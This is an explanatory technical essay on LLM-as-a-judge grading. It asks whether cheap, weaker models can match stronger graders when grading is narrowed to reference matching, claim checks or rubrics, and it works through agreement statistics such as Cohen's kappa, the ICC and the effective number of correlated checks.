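# When Narrow Grading Tasks Let Weak Models Agree with Strong Ones

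## What is a weak grader, and how is agreement between graders measured?

A grader is a model or a person that gives a verdict on an AI model's output, such as a score, a choice between two answers, or a yes or no. Developers need very large numbers of verdicts to compare models on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and to supply the reward signal in training. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) explain that language models came to be used as graders because two older methods had faults. Human experts grade with understanding, but they are expensive, hard to scale and not very consistent. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE cost almost nothing, but they score a text by the words it shares with a reference text, so they miss good answers that use other words. A language model can read for meaning and grade as many outputs as developers will pay for. Gu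 and colleagues write this as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where a model P receives the output x together with a context C, which holds the instructions and any reference material, and produces the evaluation E. Replacing an expensive grader with a cheaper one changes P, while decomposition, which splits one grading task into smaller ones and combines their verdicts, changes C.

Anthropic's most powerful model for general use, Claude Fable 5.2, costs 80 times as much per token as its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at the small model's lowest rate. Tokens are the word fragments by which providers bill. Fable costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Haiku starts at $0.10 and $0.50, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Haiku 5.5*, which recommends the model for classification and extraction.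 That rate covers prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5*, and few grading calls are nearly that long. If a grader reads 1,500 tokens and writes 100 for each verdict, a million verdicts cost about $16,000 with Fable and $200 with Haiku. Specialised classifiers cost even less. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) paid $0.063 to judge about 5,000 criteria with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities over permitted answers and writes no text. Gemini 3.8 Flash, itself a budget model, cost 325 times as much for the same work.

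A strong grader is the more capable and more expensive of two graders on the same grading task, and a weak grader is the less capable and cheaper one. The weak graders in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, which are weak only relative to the larger models from the same companies. Price is a proxy for capability. Vendors do not publish the size of their models, so *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) uses list prices instead, and reports ratios because dollar amounts go out of date faster. But the proxy is not always reliable. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) found that two low-cost models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, matched human votes more closely than the much larger Claude Opus 5.5 did, though this may only mean that their preferences are closer to the voters'.

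Part of the interest in weak graders comes from AI safety, where the less capable party may be a human. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising an AI system that is more capable than its overseer. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs, and proposes studying it early, on tasks where specialists succeed but both unaided laypeople and current models fail. In a first experiment, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant answered test questions better than the assistant alone or people without it. Several proposals in this field, including debate and amplification, rely on splitting a hard judgment into pieces small enough for the overseer. Researchers can measure how well such splitting works by having a weaker model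 check a stronger one's work.

### One answer, graded four ways

Take the question "Why was the Mars Climate Orbiter lost in 1999?" The reference answer, meaning the answer that the grader receives as correct, is that one team's software gave thruster impulse in pound-force seconds where the other team's software expected newton-seconds. (One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigators worked from figures that were wrong by that factor.) Suppose a model replies:

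> A mix-up over units caused the loss of the orbiter. Lockheed Martin's software gave the thrusters' impulse in pound-force seconds, while NASA's software expected newton-seconds. As a result, the spacecraft reached Mars at a higher altitude than planned.

The first two sentences are right and the third is wrong. NASA had planned for the spacecraft to pass about 226 km above the surface, but later calculations put its actual path within 57 km of the surface, too deep in the atmosphere for it to survive.

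A grader that marks this reply as a whole, say from 1 to 10, must know or work out what happened, notice the slip about altitude, and decide how much that slip should lower the score when the account of the cause is correct. It could defend either an 8 or a 5.

Semantic matching is a narrower task, in which the grader decides whether the reply means the same as the reference answer, given the question. The reply here is a match, and its error about altitude doesn't affect the verdict because the reference answer doesn't mention altitude.

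The other two narrow tasks produce several verdicts each. In claim extraction, a model rewrites the reply as separate statements, and a grader checks each one against evidence. In rubric grading, the grader applies a rubric, which is the written scoring standard for a task. The rubric lists criteria, and the grader judges each one met or unmet or rates it on a scale. Some rubrics also include a reference answer. A rubric made only of yes/no questions is called a checklist.

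| Task | Item | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claim extraction | Lockheed Martin's software gave the orbiter's thruster impulse in pound-force seconds. | True |
| | NASA's software expected the impulse in newton-seconds. | True |
| | The mismatch of units led to the loss of the orbiter. | True |
| | The orbiter reached Mars at a higher altitude than planned. | False |
| Checklist | Does the reply blame a mismatch of units? | Yes |
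| | Does the reply name both units? | Yes |
| | Does the reply identify the quantity as thruster impulse? | Yes |
| | Does the reply mention that NASA's own checks failed to catch the mismatch? | No |

Both lists give the reply three out of four, but for different reasons. In claim checking, it lost a mark for the false altitude, which the checklist has no item for. On the checklist, it lost a mark for an omission, which claim checking cannot detect because it covers only the statements the reply makes. Two graders could therefore agree on every item and still leave open whether the fair score is 100%, 75% or something lower, since much of that depends on how the items were written.

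### Raw agreement and kappa

Agreement is how often graders give the same verdict, whether or not it is right. The simplest measure, raw agreement, is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. Raw agreement is high whenever one verdict dominates. Two graders that mark nearly every item "met" will agree on nearly every item, even if neither has read the answers.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

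κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each grader assigned its verdicts at random while keeping its own share of "met" verdicts. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means the graders agree less often than expected by chance.

Say two graders each judge 100 criteria. Both call 86 of them met and both call 4 unmet. They split on the other 10, five in each direction. Raw agreement is 90%. Each grader has said "met" 91 times and "unmet" 9 times, so by chance they would both say "met" on 0.91 × 0.91 of the criteria and both say "unmet" on 0.09 × 0.09. Those products add up to 0.836. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), which is 0.39. Now keep the ten splits and balance the rest:

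| | Mostly "met" | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders say met | 86 | 45 |
| Both graders say unmet | 4 | 45 |
| Only the first says met | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says met | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.836 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.80 |

The formula is equivalent to one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to chance disagreement. The graders disagreed on ten criteria in both cases, but chance would produce 50 disagreements in the balanced case and only 16 when nearly everything passes, so the ratio is higher and the result is lower. The unmet criteria also show the difference. In the first column, at least one grader called 14 criteria unmet, and both graders agreed on 4 of them. In the second column, they agreed on 45 of 55. If the purpose of grading is to find failures, "90% agreement" makes the first pair of graders look much better than they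 are.

The same effect appears in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who gave the same yes/no rating to 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. With 52 shared "yes" ratings and one shared "no", kappa was 0.18. Changing the shared ratings to 27 "yes" and 26 "no", without changing the disagreements, raised kappa to 0.77. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three AI models check whether replies followed instructions on matters such as tone and audience. Any two of the graders gave the same verdict on 94–96% of rubric items, but about 90% of items passed under every grader, and kappa was only 0.53–0.64.

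Correcting for chance can even reverse the order of two graders. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that on *JudgeBench*, a benchmark for testing graders, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher raw match than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.964 against 0.956, leaving out ties) but a lower kappa (0.841 against 0.875).

A low kappa can come from poor graders or from a sample with hardly any failures. *Autorubric* (2026) gives an extreme case from graded chemistry answers. On a criterion that 93% of answers met, kappa was near 0 although accuracy was high, since a grader could reach 93% accuracy by saying "met" every time. The result on that criterion doesn't show whether the grader is any good. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to the corrected measures because safety data often consist almost entirely of one verdict. The share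 of "met" verdicts belongs beside them too. A reader can rebuild the whole table above from raw agreement, kappa and that share if the graders are about equally lenient.

### More graders, and scores on a scale

Scott's pi uses kappa's formula but calculates p_e, the agreement expected by chance, differently. It pools the two graders' verdicts and assumes that both graders say "met" at the same rate. In the worked example the graders are equally lenient, so pi and kappa are equal. If all ten splits had gone one way, with one grader saying "met" 96 times and the other 86, kappa would have risen to 0.41, while pi would have stayed at 0.39. Kappa rises because its p_e takes the difference in leniency into account, which is a drawback when leniency may be one of the things that separate a weak grader from a strong one. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) began with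 kappa but changed to pi because of objections to kappa in the statistical literature. They compared model graders with human ones on trivia answers and found that some graders with more than 90% raw agreement still gave a model a total score over 10 points away from the human figure.

Krippendorff's alpha extends chance-corrected agreement to any number of graders, to missing verdicts, and to ordered scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. It equals one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, the same form as kappa above. For two graders giving yes/no verdicts on a fair number of items, alpha is almost equal to Scott's pi.

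Numerical scores call for the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Several versions exist. Lin uses the one that statisticians label ICC(2,1), which asks whether graders give the same score and does not settle for the same order:

ICC(2,1) = (MS_R − MS_E) / (MS_R + (k − 1) · MS_E + (k/n) · (MS_C − MS_E))

There are n answers and k graders. The MS terms are mean squares, which measure variation in an analysis of variance. MS_R is for differences between answers, MS_C is for differences between graders, and MS_E is for the remaining variation. The ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers themselves, and an ICC of 1 means the graders are interchangeable.

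If one grader gives three answers 9, 5 and 2, and another gives them 8, 4 and 1, then MS_R is 24.67, MS_C is 1.5 and MS_E is 0, so the ICC is 24.67 / 25.67, or 0.96. If the first grader instead gives 6, 5 and 4 and the second gives 5, 4 and 3, MS_R falls to 2 and the ICC to 0.67. The graders differ by exactly one point on every answer in both cases, but the ICC is lower in the second because the answers' scores are closer together. Similarly, kappa changed with the share of "met" verdicts even though the splits stayed the same.

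In Lin's study of examination answers, the ICC was 0.466 on questions whose examining board had published no criteria, against 0.94 or more on the others. Yet the gap between the highest and lowest grader on the same answer averaged 0.080 of full marks on those questions, slightly less than on the questions with multi-level criteria (0.085 and 0.092). The ICC was low because the answers had all received nearly the same mark, which left little variation between them.

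### Agreement and accuracy

These statistics measure how closely two sets of verdicts match, whether or not either set is correct. Accuracy is how often a grader's verdict matches the best available truth, usually expert labels or a formal check. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives the older terms from medical statistics, which are reliability for agreement between raters and validity for agreement between a rater and a gold standard. The same formula is used for both, so a kappa means little unless the reader knows what is being compared. The 0.53–0.64 that Xu and colleagues report is agreement between graders, while Han and Kim's median kappa of 0.22 is between graders and human voters.

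Disagreement between two graders limits their average accuracy. When they split on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so graders that split on 10 criteria in 100 have made at least 10 errors between them, and their average accuracy cannot exceed 95%. But high agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy. The same graders could be wrong on all 90 criteria where they agree, which would make their average accuracy 5%. That extreme doesn't happen in practice, but Rao and Callison-Burch found that graders agreed with one another more than with human labels on all seven of their sets of graded-scale criteria.

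Lin had no human markers, so the study included planted answers whose correct scores were known in advance. A blank sheet should earn nothing, and the graders gave it zero in all 432 gradings. A sheet holding the official answers should earn close to full marks, and it averaged 0.990. These results rule out graders that agree with each other on nonsensical scores. They are weaker evidence about half-right answers, such as the reply about the orbiter, which cause most of the difficulty in grading.

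The human verdicts that graders are compared against also vary in quality. Thakur and colleagues could rely on theirs because individual annotators matched the majority of three 98.5% of the time. Han and Kim had one vote from one anonymous user for each pair of replies, and they say they cannot separate a bias common to all the graders from the whims of the voters.

### Agreement on answers and agreement on rankings

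Many people who use graders care more about which model ranks higher than about any single verdict, and graders can agree on one without agreeing on the other. If a grader wrongly passes a share f of bad answers and wrongly fails a share g of good ones, a model whose true rate of good answers is q appears to score f + q(1 − f − g). As long as f and g are the same for every model and add up to less than 1, a better model still gets a higher score. With f at 0.3 and g at 0.1, true rates of 60% and 70% become 66% and 72%, so both scores are wrong but the order is right. But if the grader passes half of the worse model's bad answers and its other error rates stay the same, that model scores 74% and ranks first.

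The first pattern fits what Xu and colleagues saw. Changing the grader moved a model's score by 7.1 points on average, nearly always in the same direction, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient grader for 12 of the 14 models. But the rankings hardly changed. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings, was at least 0.97 for every pair of graders. Thakur and colleagues saw the same pattern with a much weaker grader. Mistral 7B, a small open model, had a pi of only 0.66 against human verdicts, yet its ranking of nine models correlated with the human ranking at 0.98.

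Han and Kim's preregistered study is the counterexample. Five graders chose between pairs of replies in 4,000 comparisons drawn from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models. The study compared each grader's ranking of nine models with the human ranking using Kendall's tau, which is the number of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, and the median of 0.67 fell short of the study's preset stability threshold of 0.8. Of the 36 pairs, the best graders reversed 2 and the worst, GPT-6 Luna, reversed 15. Some of the errors depended on which model had written the reply, as in the exception to the order above. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Flash-Lite all favoured models from their own company more than the voters did, and Luna strongly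 favoured Anthropic's.

The width of the question may not fully explain the contrast, because the studies differ in other ways too. Graders in *ComplexIF* checked specific requirements, while those in the Arena study chose whichever reply they thought better. But Xu and colleagues compared graders with each other, and Han and Kim compared them with people. A bias shared by the graders would go unseen in the first comparison and count as error in the second. Stable rankings are also of limited help to anyone who acts on individual verdicts, for instance to reward an answer in training or block an output, because errors in single verdicts cannot average out.

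## Why would a narrower question need a less capable grader?

Splitting a grading task into narrower questions can change several things at once. The grader may receive knowledge it lacks, it has less to interpret, and it may return fewer verdicts per call. Its mistakes are also spread across many small checks, so they can partly cancel out. Any of these changes could bring a weak grader's verdicts closer to a strong grader's, but they imply different results and stop helping in different circumstances.

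### Four mechanisms

A grader that has the reference answer to the orbiter question only has to compare two texts, and doesn't need to know why the spacecraft was lost. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, compare a grader without a reference to a student who marks an exam without an answer key and couldn't have answered the questions. If graders fail because they lack knowledge, a reference should help most on questions they would get wrong themselves, and weak graders should gain most because they get more wrong. Krumdick and colleagues did find the largest gains on questions their graders could not answer. The reference also has to be correct. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a reference helps when only one answer is acceptable and harms grading when it is one good answer among many. The grader also has to follow the reference, and *Judging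 Against the Reference* (2026) found that models often don't when it conflicts with what they learned in training.

Graders that know the same facts can still interpret a question differently. Two of them might give the orbiter reply an 8 and a 5, and one grader might give it both scores on different occasions. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 models give overall ratings to single responses and found that a model's ratings changed from run to run and bunched near the top of the scale. Missing knowledge can't explain the changes, because the model knew the same things in every run. If a precise question helps by leaving less to interpret, agreement should rise even between equally capable graders, and the remaining disagreements should mostly concern the vaguest criteria. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found such a concentration in *Small Language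 Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, when they checked 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand. Most of their disagreements with the model concerned qualities such as completeness and clarity, and few concerned facts or explicit constraints.

The number of verdicts per call, or decision load, may matter too. A grader that judges twenty criteria in one call has to find the relevant passage for each and keep the verdicts apart. If this strains a weak grader, its accuracy on a given criterion should fall as the call includes more criteria, even if the wording of that criterion stays the same. The remedy would be to split the criteria across more calls.

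Cancellation can make the total more accurate than the separate verdicts, because a grader that wrongly fails one criterion may wrongly pass another. Unlike the other three, it doesn't improve any single verdict. It should help strong and weak graders alike, and help more when there are more checks, but it doesn't help when one verdict decides the outcome.

Most experiments change more than one of these things, which makes the mechanisms hard to separate. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate them better than most in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, where they tested 11 graders with a basic prompt, with more detailed instructions, and with instructions plus a reference. The accuracy of Llama 3 8B, a small model, rose from 60% to 72% with the detailed instructions and to 78% with the reference added, so clearer instructions helped more than the reference. Averaged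 over all 11 graders, the reference helped more, with accuracy rising from 72% to 74% and then to 79%.

### Writing the standard once

A strong model can supply the reference or rubric that the weak grader needs. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a rubric that depends only on the prompt, so the same rubric applies to every response to that prompt. The strong model then runs once per prompt, and the weak grader runs once for each criterion on each response.

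Suppose a training run produces eight responses to a prompt and checks each against ten criteria, one per call. At the prices and token counts used earlier, the 80 verdicts cost $1.28 with Claude Fable 5.2 and under 2 cents with Claude Haiku 5.5. Having Fable write the rubric adds about 9 cents, if it reads 1,000 tokens and writes 2,000. The total is about 10 cents with Fable writing and Haiku grading, against $1.37 with Fable doing both. Further responses to the same prompt add only the cost of grading, because the rubric can be reused. Shi and colleagues used this pattern at a larger scale. They paid about $40 for DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, to write 60,000 reference answers, which models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour) then used in 600,000 comparisons per training run.

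Using rubrics can save money on grading, but someone still has to supply the knowledge that goes into them, and the rubric writer may need help. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that rubrics brought small graders closer to large ones, but that results also depended on where the rubrics came from. Models trained on rubrics that an AI model wrote without a reference answer scored 32.0% on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. When the AI model had a reference answer while writing the rubrics, the score was 35.9%, about the same as the 34.8% from human-written rubrics.

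### Passing every check, or counting the checks passed

How much small errors matter depends on how the verdicts are combined. Take ten checks, each right 95% of the time, with independent errors. If an answer must pass all ten, a perfect answer passes with probability

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

An answer with one flaw passes only if the grader misses the flaw and judges the other nine criteria correctly:

0.05 × 0.95⁹ = 0.03

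The rule stops nearly all flawed answers but also rejects 40% of perfect ones. To accept 95% of perfect answers, each check would have to be right 99.5% of the time. A grader that looks excellent on single criteria can therefore be unreliable at determining whether an answer meets all of them. When errors fall on the same answers, the rule wrongly rejects fewer of them.

If the score is the share of checks passed, a perfect answer averages 0.95 and an answer with one flaw averages 0.86, both with a standard deviation of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10), or about 0.07. When the grader scores one answer of each kind, the perfect one scores higher 70% of the time, ties 23% of the time, and scores lower 7% of the time. The score is therefore usable for ranking, though it is a weak signal in a single comparison.

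More checks reduce the scatter, but they don't always make a flaw easier to see. With 40 checks, the standard deviation falls to 0.034, but a flaw that affects only one criterion lowers the average score by 0.0225 instead of the earlier 0.09, so the gap has shrunk faster than the noise. Averaging over many checks helps when the better answer is better on many criteria, but it can hide a single serious fault. If a rubric includes one essential requirement, such as a safe dose in a medical answer, it needs to give that requirement a large weight or a separate pass mark.

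### Checks that err together

So far the errors have been independent. Let each check have error variance σ², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two checks. The sum of k checks contains k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of their average:

Var = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Independent checks would give σ²/k, so k correlated checks are worth only

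k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. Ten checks with r = 0.3 are worth 10 / 3.7, or about 2.7. In the example above, the standard deviation of the score would rise from 0.07 to 0.13, which is more than the 0.09 that separates a perfect answer from one with a flaw.

| Number of checks | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
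| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 |

The effective number of checks can never exceed 1/r, a limit that *RoPoLL* (2026) derives for panels of graders. At r = 0.3, going from ten checks to a hundred adds the equivalent of about half an independent check. The formula is exact only when all the checks have the same error variance, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out. It also requires the correlation between the checks' errors rather than between their verdicts, since a good answer will pass many checks simply because it is good.

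Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, arrive at the same quantity when they bound the chance that a rubric picks the worse of two answers. If all criteria are equally good, equally weighted and equally correlated, their bound becomes

P(wrong choice) ≤ exp(−½ × (μ²/σ²) × k_eff)

Here μ is how far a criterion's verdict leans towards the better answer on average, and σ² is the variance of its noise. The upper bound on the chance of a wrong choice falls exponentially with the effective number of criteria, so adding criteria that repeat one another hardly lowers it. The bound assumes that μ is positive for every criterion. A criterion that tends to favour the worse answer does harm however accurately the grader applies it.

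### The Spearman–Brown formula

Test theory has a formula that looks almost the same. Charles Spearman and William Brown published it independently in 1910 to predict how the reliability of a test changes with its length. Reliability here, like the ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. If one check has reliability ρ, the average of k checks has reliability

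R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This follows from splitting the variance of one check's verdicts, scaled to 1, into a part ρ that reflects real differences in quality and a part 1 − ρ that is error. Averaging k checks leaves the real part unchanged and cuts the error to (1 − ρ)/k. The reliability R is the real part divided by the new total. This assumes that all the checks measure the same quality equally well and that their errors are independent and have equal variance. Under those assumptions, ρ is also the correlation between the verdicts of any two checks. With ρ = 0.3, ten checks have a reliability of 0.3 / 0.37, or 0.81, and reaching 0.90 takes 21 checks.

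The calculation of the effective number used the same 0.3 and 3.7 but gave a much worse result. Ten checks whose verdicts correlate at 0.3 make a fairly reliable test if the correlation comes from real quality, but they are equivalent to only 2.7 independent checks if it comes from shared errors. The verdicts alone don't show which case applies, and the Spearman–Brown formula counts any bias common to all the checks as real quality. Telling the two cases apart requires some answers whose correct verdicts are known.

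### How noisy is a single check?

The 95% in these examples was an assumption. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) measured part of the error. They had GPT-5.5, with its reasoning turned off, judge one criterion at a time with a single word, and collected three independent verdicts for each response and criterion. Across three sets of medical and science rubrics, pairs of these verdicts agreed 94.9% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.87.

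If every verdict has the same chance e of differing from the grader's usual verdict on that item, two verdicts differ with probability 2e(1 − e). Agreement of 94.9% then implies that e is 2.6%, and ten such checks would all match the usual verdicts 77% of the time. The noise was greater on uncertain criteria, which between 10% and 90% of a model's responses met and which do the most to distinguish one response from another. Agreement on these averaged 88.9%, which implies that e is 5.9%, so random variation alone causes more error there than the worked example allowed for all causes together. Ten such checks would all match the usual verdicts only 54% of the time. Verdicts were steadier overall in a larger sample that added a fourth set of rubrics, where 1.27% differed from the majority of the three verdicts on the same item.

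All of these figures measure repeatability. A grader that misreads a criterion the same way three times gives the same verdict each time, so e is only a lower bound on the error rate. Taking the majority of repeated checks removes some of the random error but leaves the consistent error in place. For this reason, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the effective-number formula to repeated verdicts by one model. A weak grader may well be noisier than GPT-5.5, which is a strong model.

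Yazdani and colleagues also show how far real rubrics depart from the assumptions of the Spearman-Brown formula. Among criteria on which responses differed, the average correlation between verdicts on two criteria was only 0.09. Ten such criteria would have a reliability of about 0.5 under the formula. Agreement was also low when the researchers split rubrics randomly into halves and ranked the same responses by their points from each half. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was between 0.12 and 0.27. The responses in each ranking came from one model answering one prompt, so they probably differed little in quality. Criteria with similar wording also overlapped more than the responses' general quality could explain, so rephrasing a criterion several times adds less reliability than the formula predicts.

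Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, drops the assumption that all checks are alike. It gives each criterion a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and sets the chance that a response of quality z meets the criterion at

P(met) = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. A criterion is most informative about responses near its own difficulty and nearly useless for those far above or below it. Many criteria in the study were of little use in this sense. Depending on the model and the rubrics, between 52.3% and 80.5% of them received the same verdict for every response in a group, so they could not affect the ranking when the score was a simple count of points. By choosing the informative criteria as training went on, Yazdani and colleagues used about half as many verdicts and still trained a model to within 0.1 points of one trained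 in the ordinary way on all of them.

### When the argument fails

A narrow question can still be hard. "Is the third step of this proof valid?" has a one-word answer, but finding it may require a mathematician. Xie and colleagues gave graders one criterion per call, so no grader had to make several decisions at once, and accuracy still rose steeply with model size. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters matched GPT-4o's labels on 37% of criteria, weighted by importance, while one with 8 billion matched 89%. The small model scored low partly because replies in the wrong format counted as invalid. When the researchers trained a simple classifier to read the verdict from the models' internal activations, agreement rose to 80% for the small model and 91% for the larger one. Training the classifier on GPT-4o's labels made them easier to match, but the small model clearly contained more of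 the relevant information than its written verdicts showed. The remaining 11-point gap between the models suggests that part of the difficulty was in the judgment itself.

The argument also fails when the checks leave something out, as the orbiter checklist left out altitude. Adding repeats or graders makes the score a better measure of what the checklist covers, but doesn't account for the quality it omits. Badly chosen criteria can even make a capable grader worse, while criteria aimed at differences between actual responses can help. When Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the better of two responses, its accuracy was 55.6% without a rubric and 42.9% with rubrics it had written from the prompt alone. Accuracy rose to 66.8% when GPT-4o could read sample responses before writing the rubrics, and to 73.3% when the researchers also split criteria that too many of the samples met, removed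 misleading or repetitive ones, and adjusted the weights for correlation.

The third way to fail is for graders to share errors. If the strong model puts a mistake in the reference answer or rubric, every grader that follows it will repeat the mistake. Graders can also share errors when the reference answer and rubric are correct. Rao and Callison-Burch found that cheap classifiers and language models tend to be wrong in the same places. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that a panel of ten small graders carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

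## Can a small model tell whether an answer matches a reference?

A grader without a reference answer has to decide whether a reply is one of the correct answers to a question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, write this task as

R ∈ A_Q

where R is the reply and A_Q is the set of all correct answers to the question Q. In semantic matching the grader also receives a reference answer a, and only has to decide whether

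R ≡ a, given Q

Here ≡ means the two answers are equivalent in meaning or function. The definition includes the question because the question determines how much detail matters. "1999" and "the 1990s" are equivalent answers if the question asks in which decade NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, but not if it asks for the year.

Matching an answer to a reference is usually easier than grading it without one. Without a reference, an obvious way to grade a question with one correct answer is to solve it and compare the result with the reply, which requires both solving and matching. Some answers are easier to check than to find, but this helped models little on the two benchmarks where Chandak and colleagues tested it. Models succeeded about as often when they judged answer options one at a time as when they answered from scratch, though small models did worse when judging.

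Matching a reply to a reference can be harder than checking the reply directly. Suppose a question asks for any graph (a set of points joined by lines) that contains a cycle (a closed loop of lines). A grader can check a reply by following the lines. To match it to a reference graph, the grader would have to find a way to relabel the points that turns one graph into the other, and ten points can be relabelled in more than 3.6 million ways. Shortcuts exist, but the direct check is simpler. Matching can also reject a correct reply, such as a square when the reference is a triangle.

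Matching the reference is therefore the same as being correct only if the reference is correct and every other correct answer is equivalent to it. If either condition fails, a grader can compare an answer with the reference perfectly and still give the wrong verdict.

### Small graders that have the reference

Chandak and colleagues first tested graders on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote the replies, and a rule-based program that compares mathematical expressions supplied the correct verdicts. The researchers used Scott's pi to measure how well the graders agreed with those verdicts. They also tested two forms of multiple choice, in which the model does not write its own answer.

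| Method | Parameters of the grader | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 with the reference | 671 billion | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 with the reference | 1.7 billion | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 without the reference | 671 billion | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, options judged one at a time | none | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice, options shown together | none | 0.26 |

About half of the replies were right, so chance agreement was close to 0.5. A pi of 0.97 therefore means that the verdicts differed on about 1.5% of replies, and a pi of 0.72 means that they differed on about 14%. The reference affected agreement far more than a nearly 400-fold difference in model size did. Overall accuracy can also mislead. On the multiple-choice questions, judging the options one at a time put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from matching, but the two methods often disagreed about which questions the model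 had got right.

Rules can compare most mathematical answers, so a language model is more useful for grading answers in ordinary prose. Chandak and colleagues tested this kind of grading on questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two multiple-choice tests of specialist knowledge, with the options removed. Four large models answered the questions, and two of the researchers graded about 800 replies on each test by hand, using web searches and calculators. Given the reference answer, Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, agreed with the human grades almost as closely as the two researchers agreed with each other, and larger DeepSeek and Llama models agreed just as closely. Models graded less accurately without the reference. When DeepSeek v3 and OpenAI's o4-mini graded this way, more than 80% of their errors were wrong replies that they accepted.

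The two people also graded by comparing each reply with the reference, because the questions were too specialised for them to grade without it. Their labels are good evidence that a small model can compare answers as a person would, but they are based on the assumption that the reference is correct. The result also depends on when the small model came out. Llama 2 7B Chat, from July 2023, was poor at matching answers, although it has four times as many parameters as the smallest Qwen3 model in the table.

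Better references can make up for a weaker grader in other subjects too. On business and finance questions, Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B with high-quality references agreed with human annotators more closely than GPT-4o did with synthetic ones. This suggests that checking references may be a better use of money than a larger grader, though it doesn't show that the small model grades better when both have the same reference.

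Most of these questions have a single short answer. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) extend matching to 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten facts, such as the awards that a film won. They had found that grading a whole list at once agreed poorly with human judgment, so they grade it in pairs. A program pairs each item in the reply with an item in the reference, choosing the pairs that share the most words overall, and a grader then judges each pair. Unpaired items count as wrong. The default grader, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with people on 92.8% of 3,313 items, with a kappa of 0.793. A simple rule that accepted any pair with enough words in common reached 89.3% and 0.735, so most of the comparisons were easy.

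Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran then had three smaller models grade Claude Opus 4.6's answers to every question. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of items in the answer that are right with the share of reference items that the answer covers.

| Grader | Average score given | Average difference from gpt-oss-120b per question | Rank correlation with gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.346 | – | – |
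| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.362 | 0.022 | 0.973 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.345 | 0.024 | 0.966 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.354 | 0.022 | 0.972 |

The smallest grader did as well as the one nearly seven times its size, even though it mostly couldn't answer the questions itself, scoring only 0.051 on them without extended reasoning. We would expect this if the reference supplies knowledge that the grader lacks.

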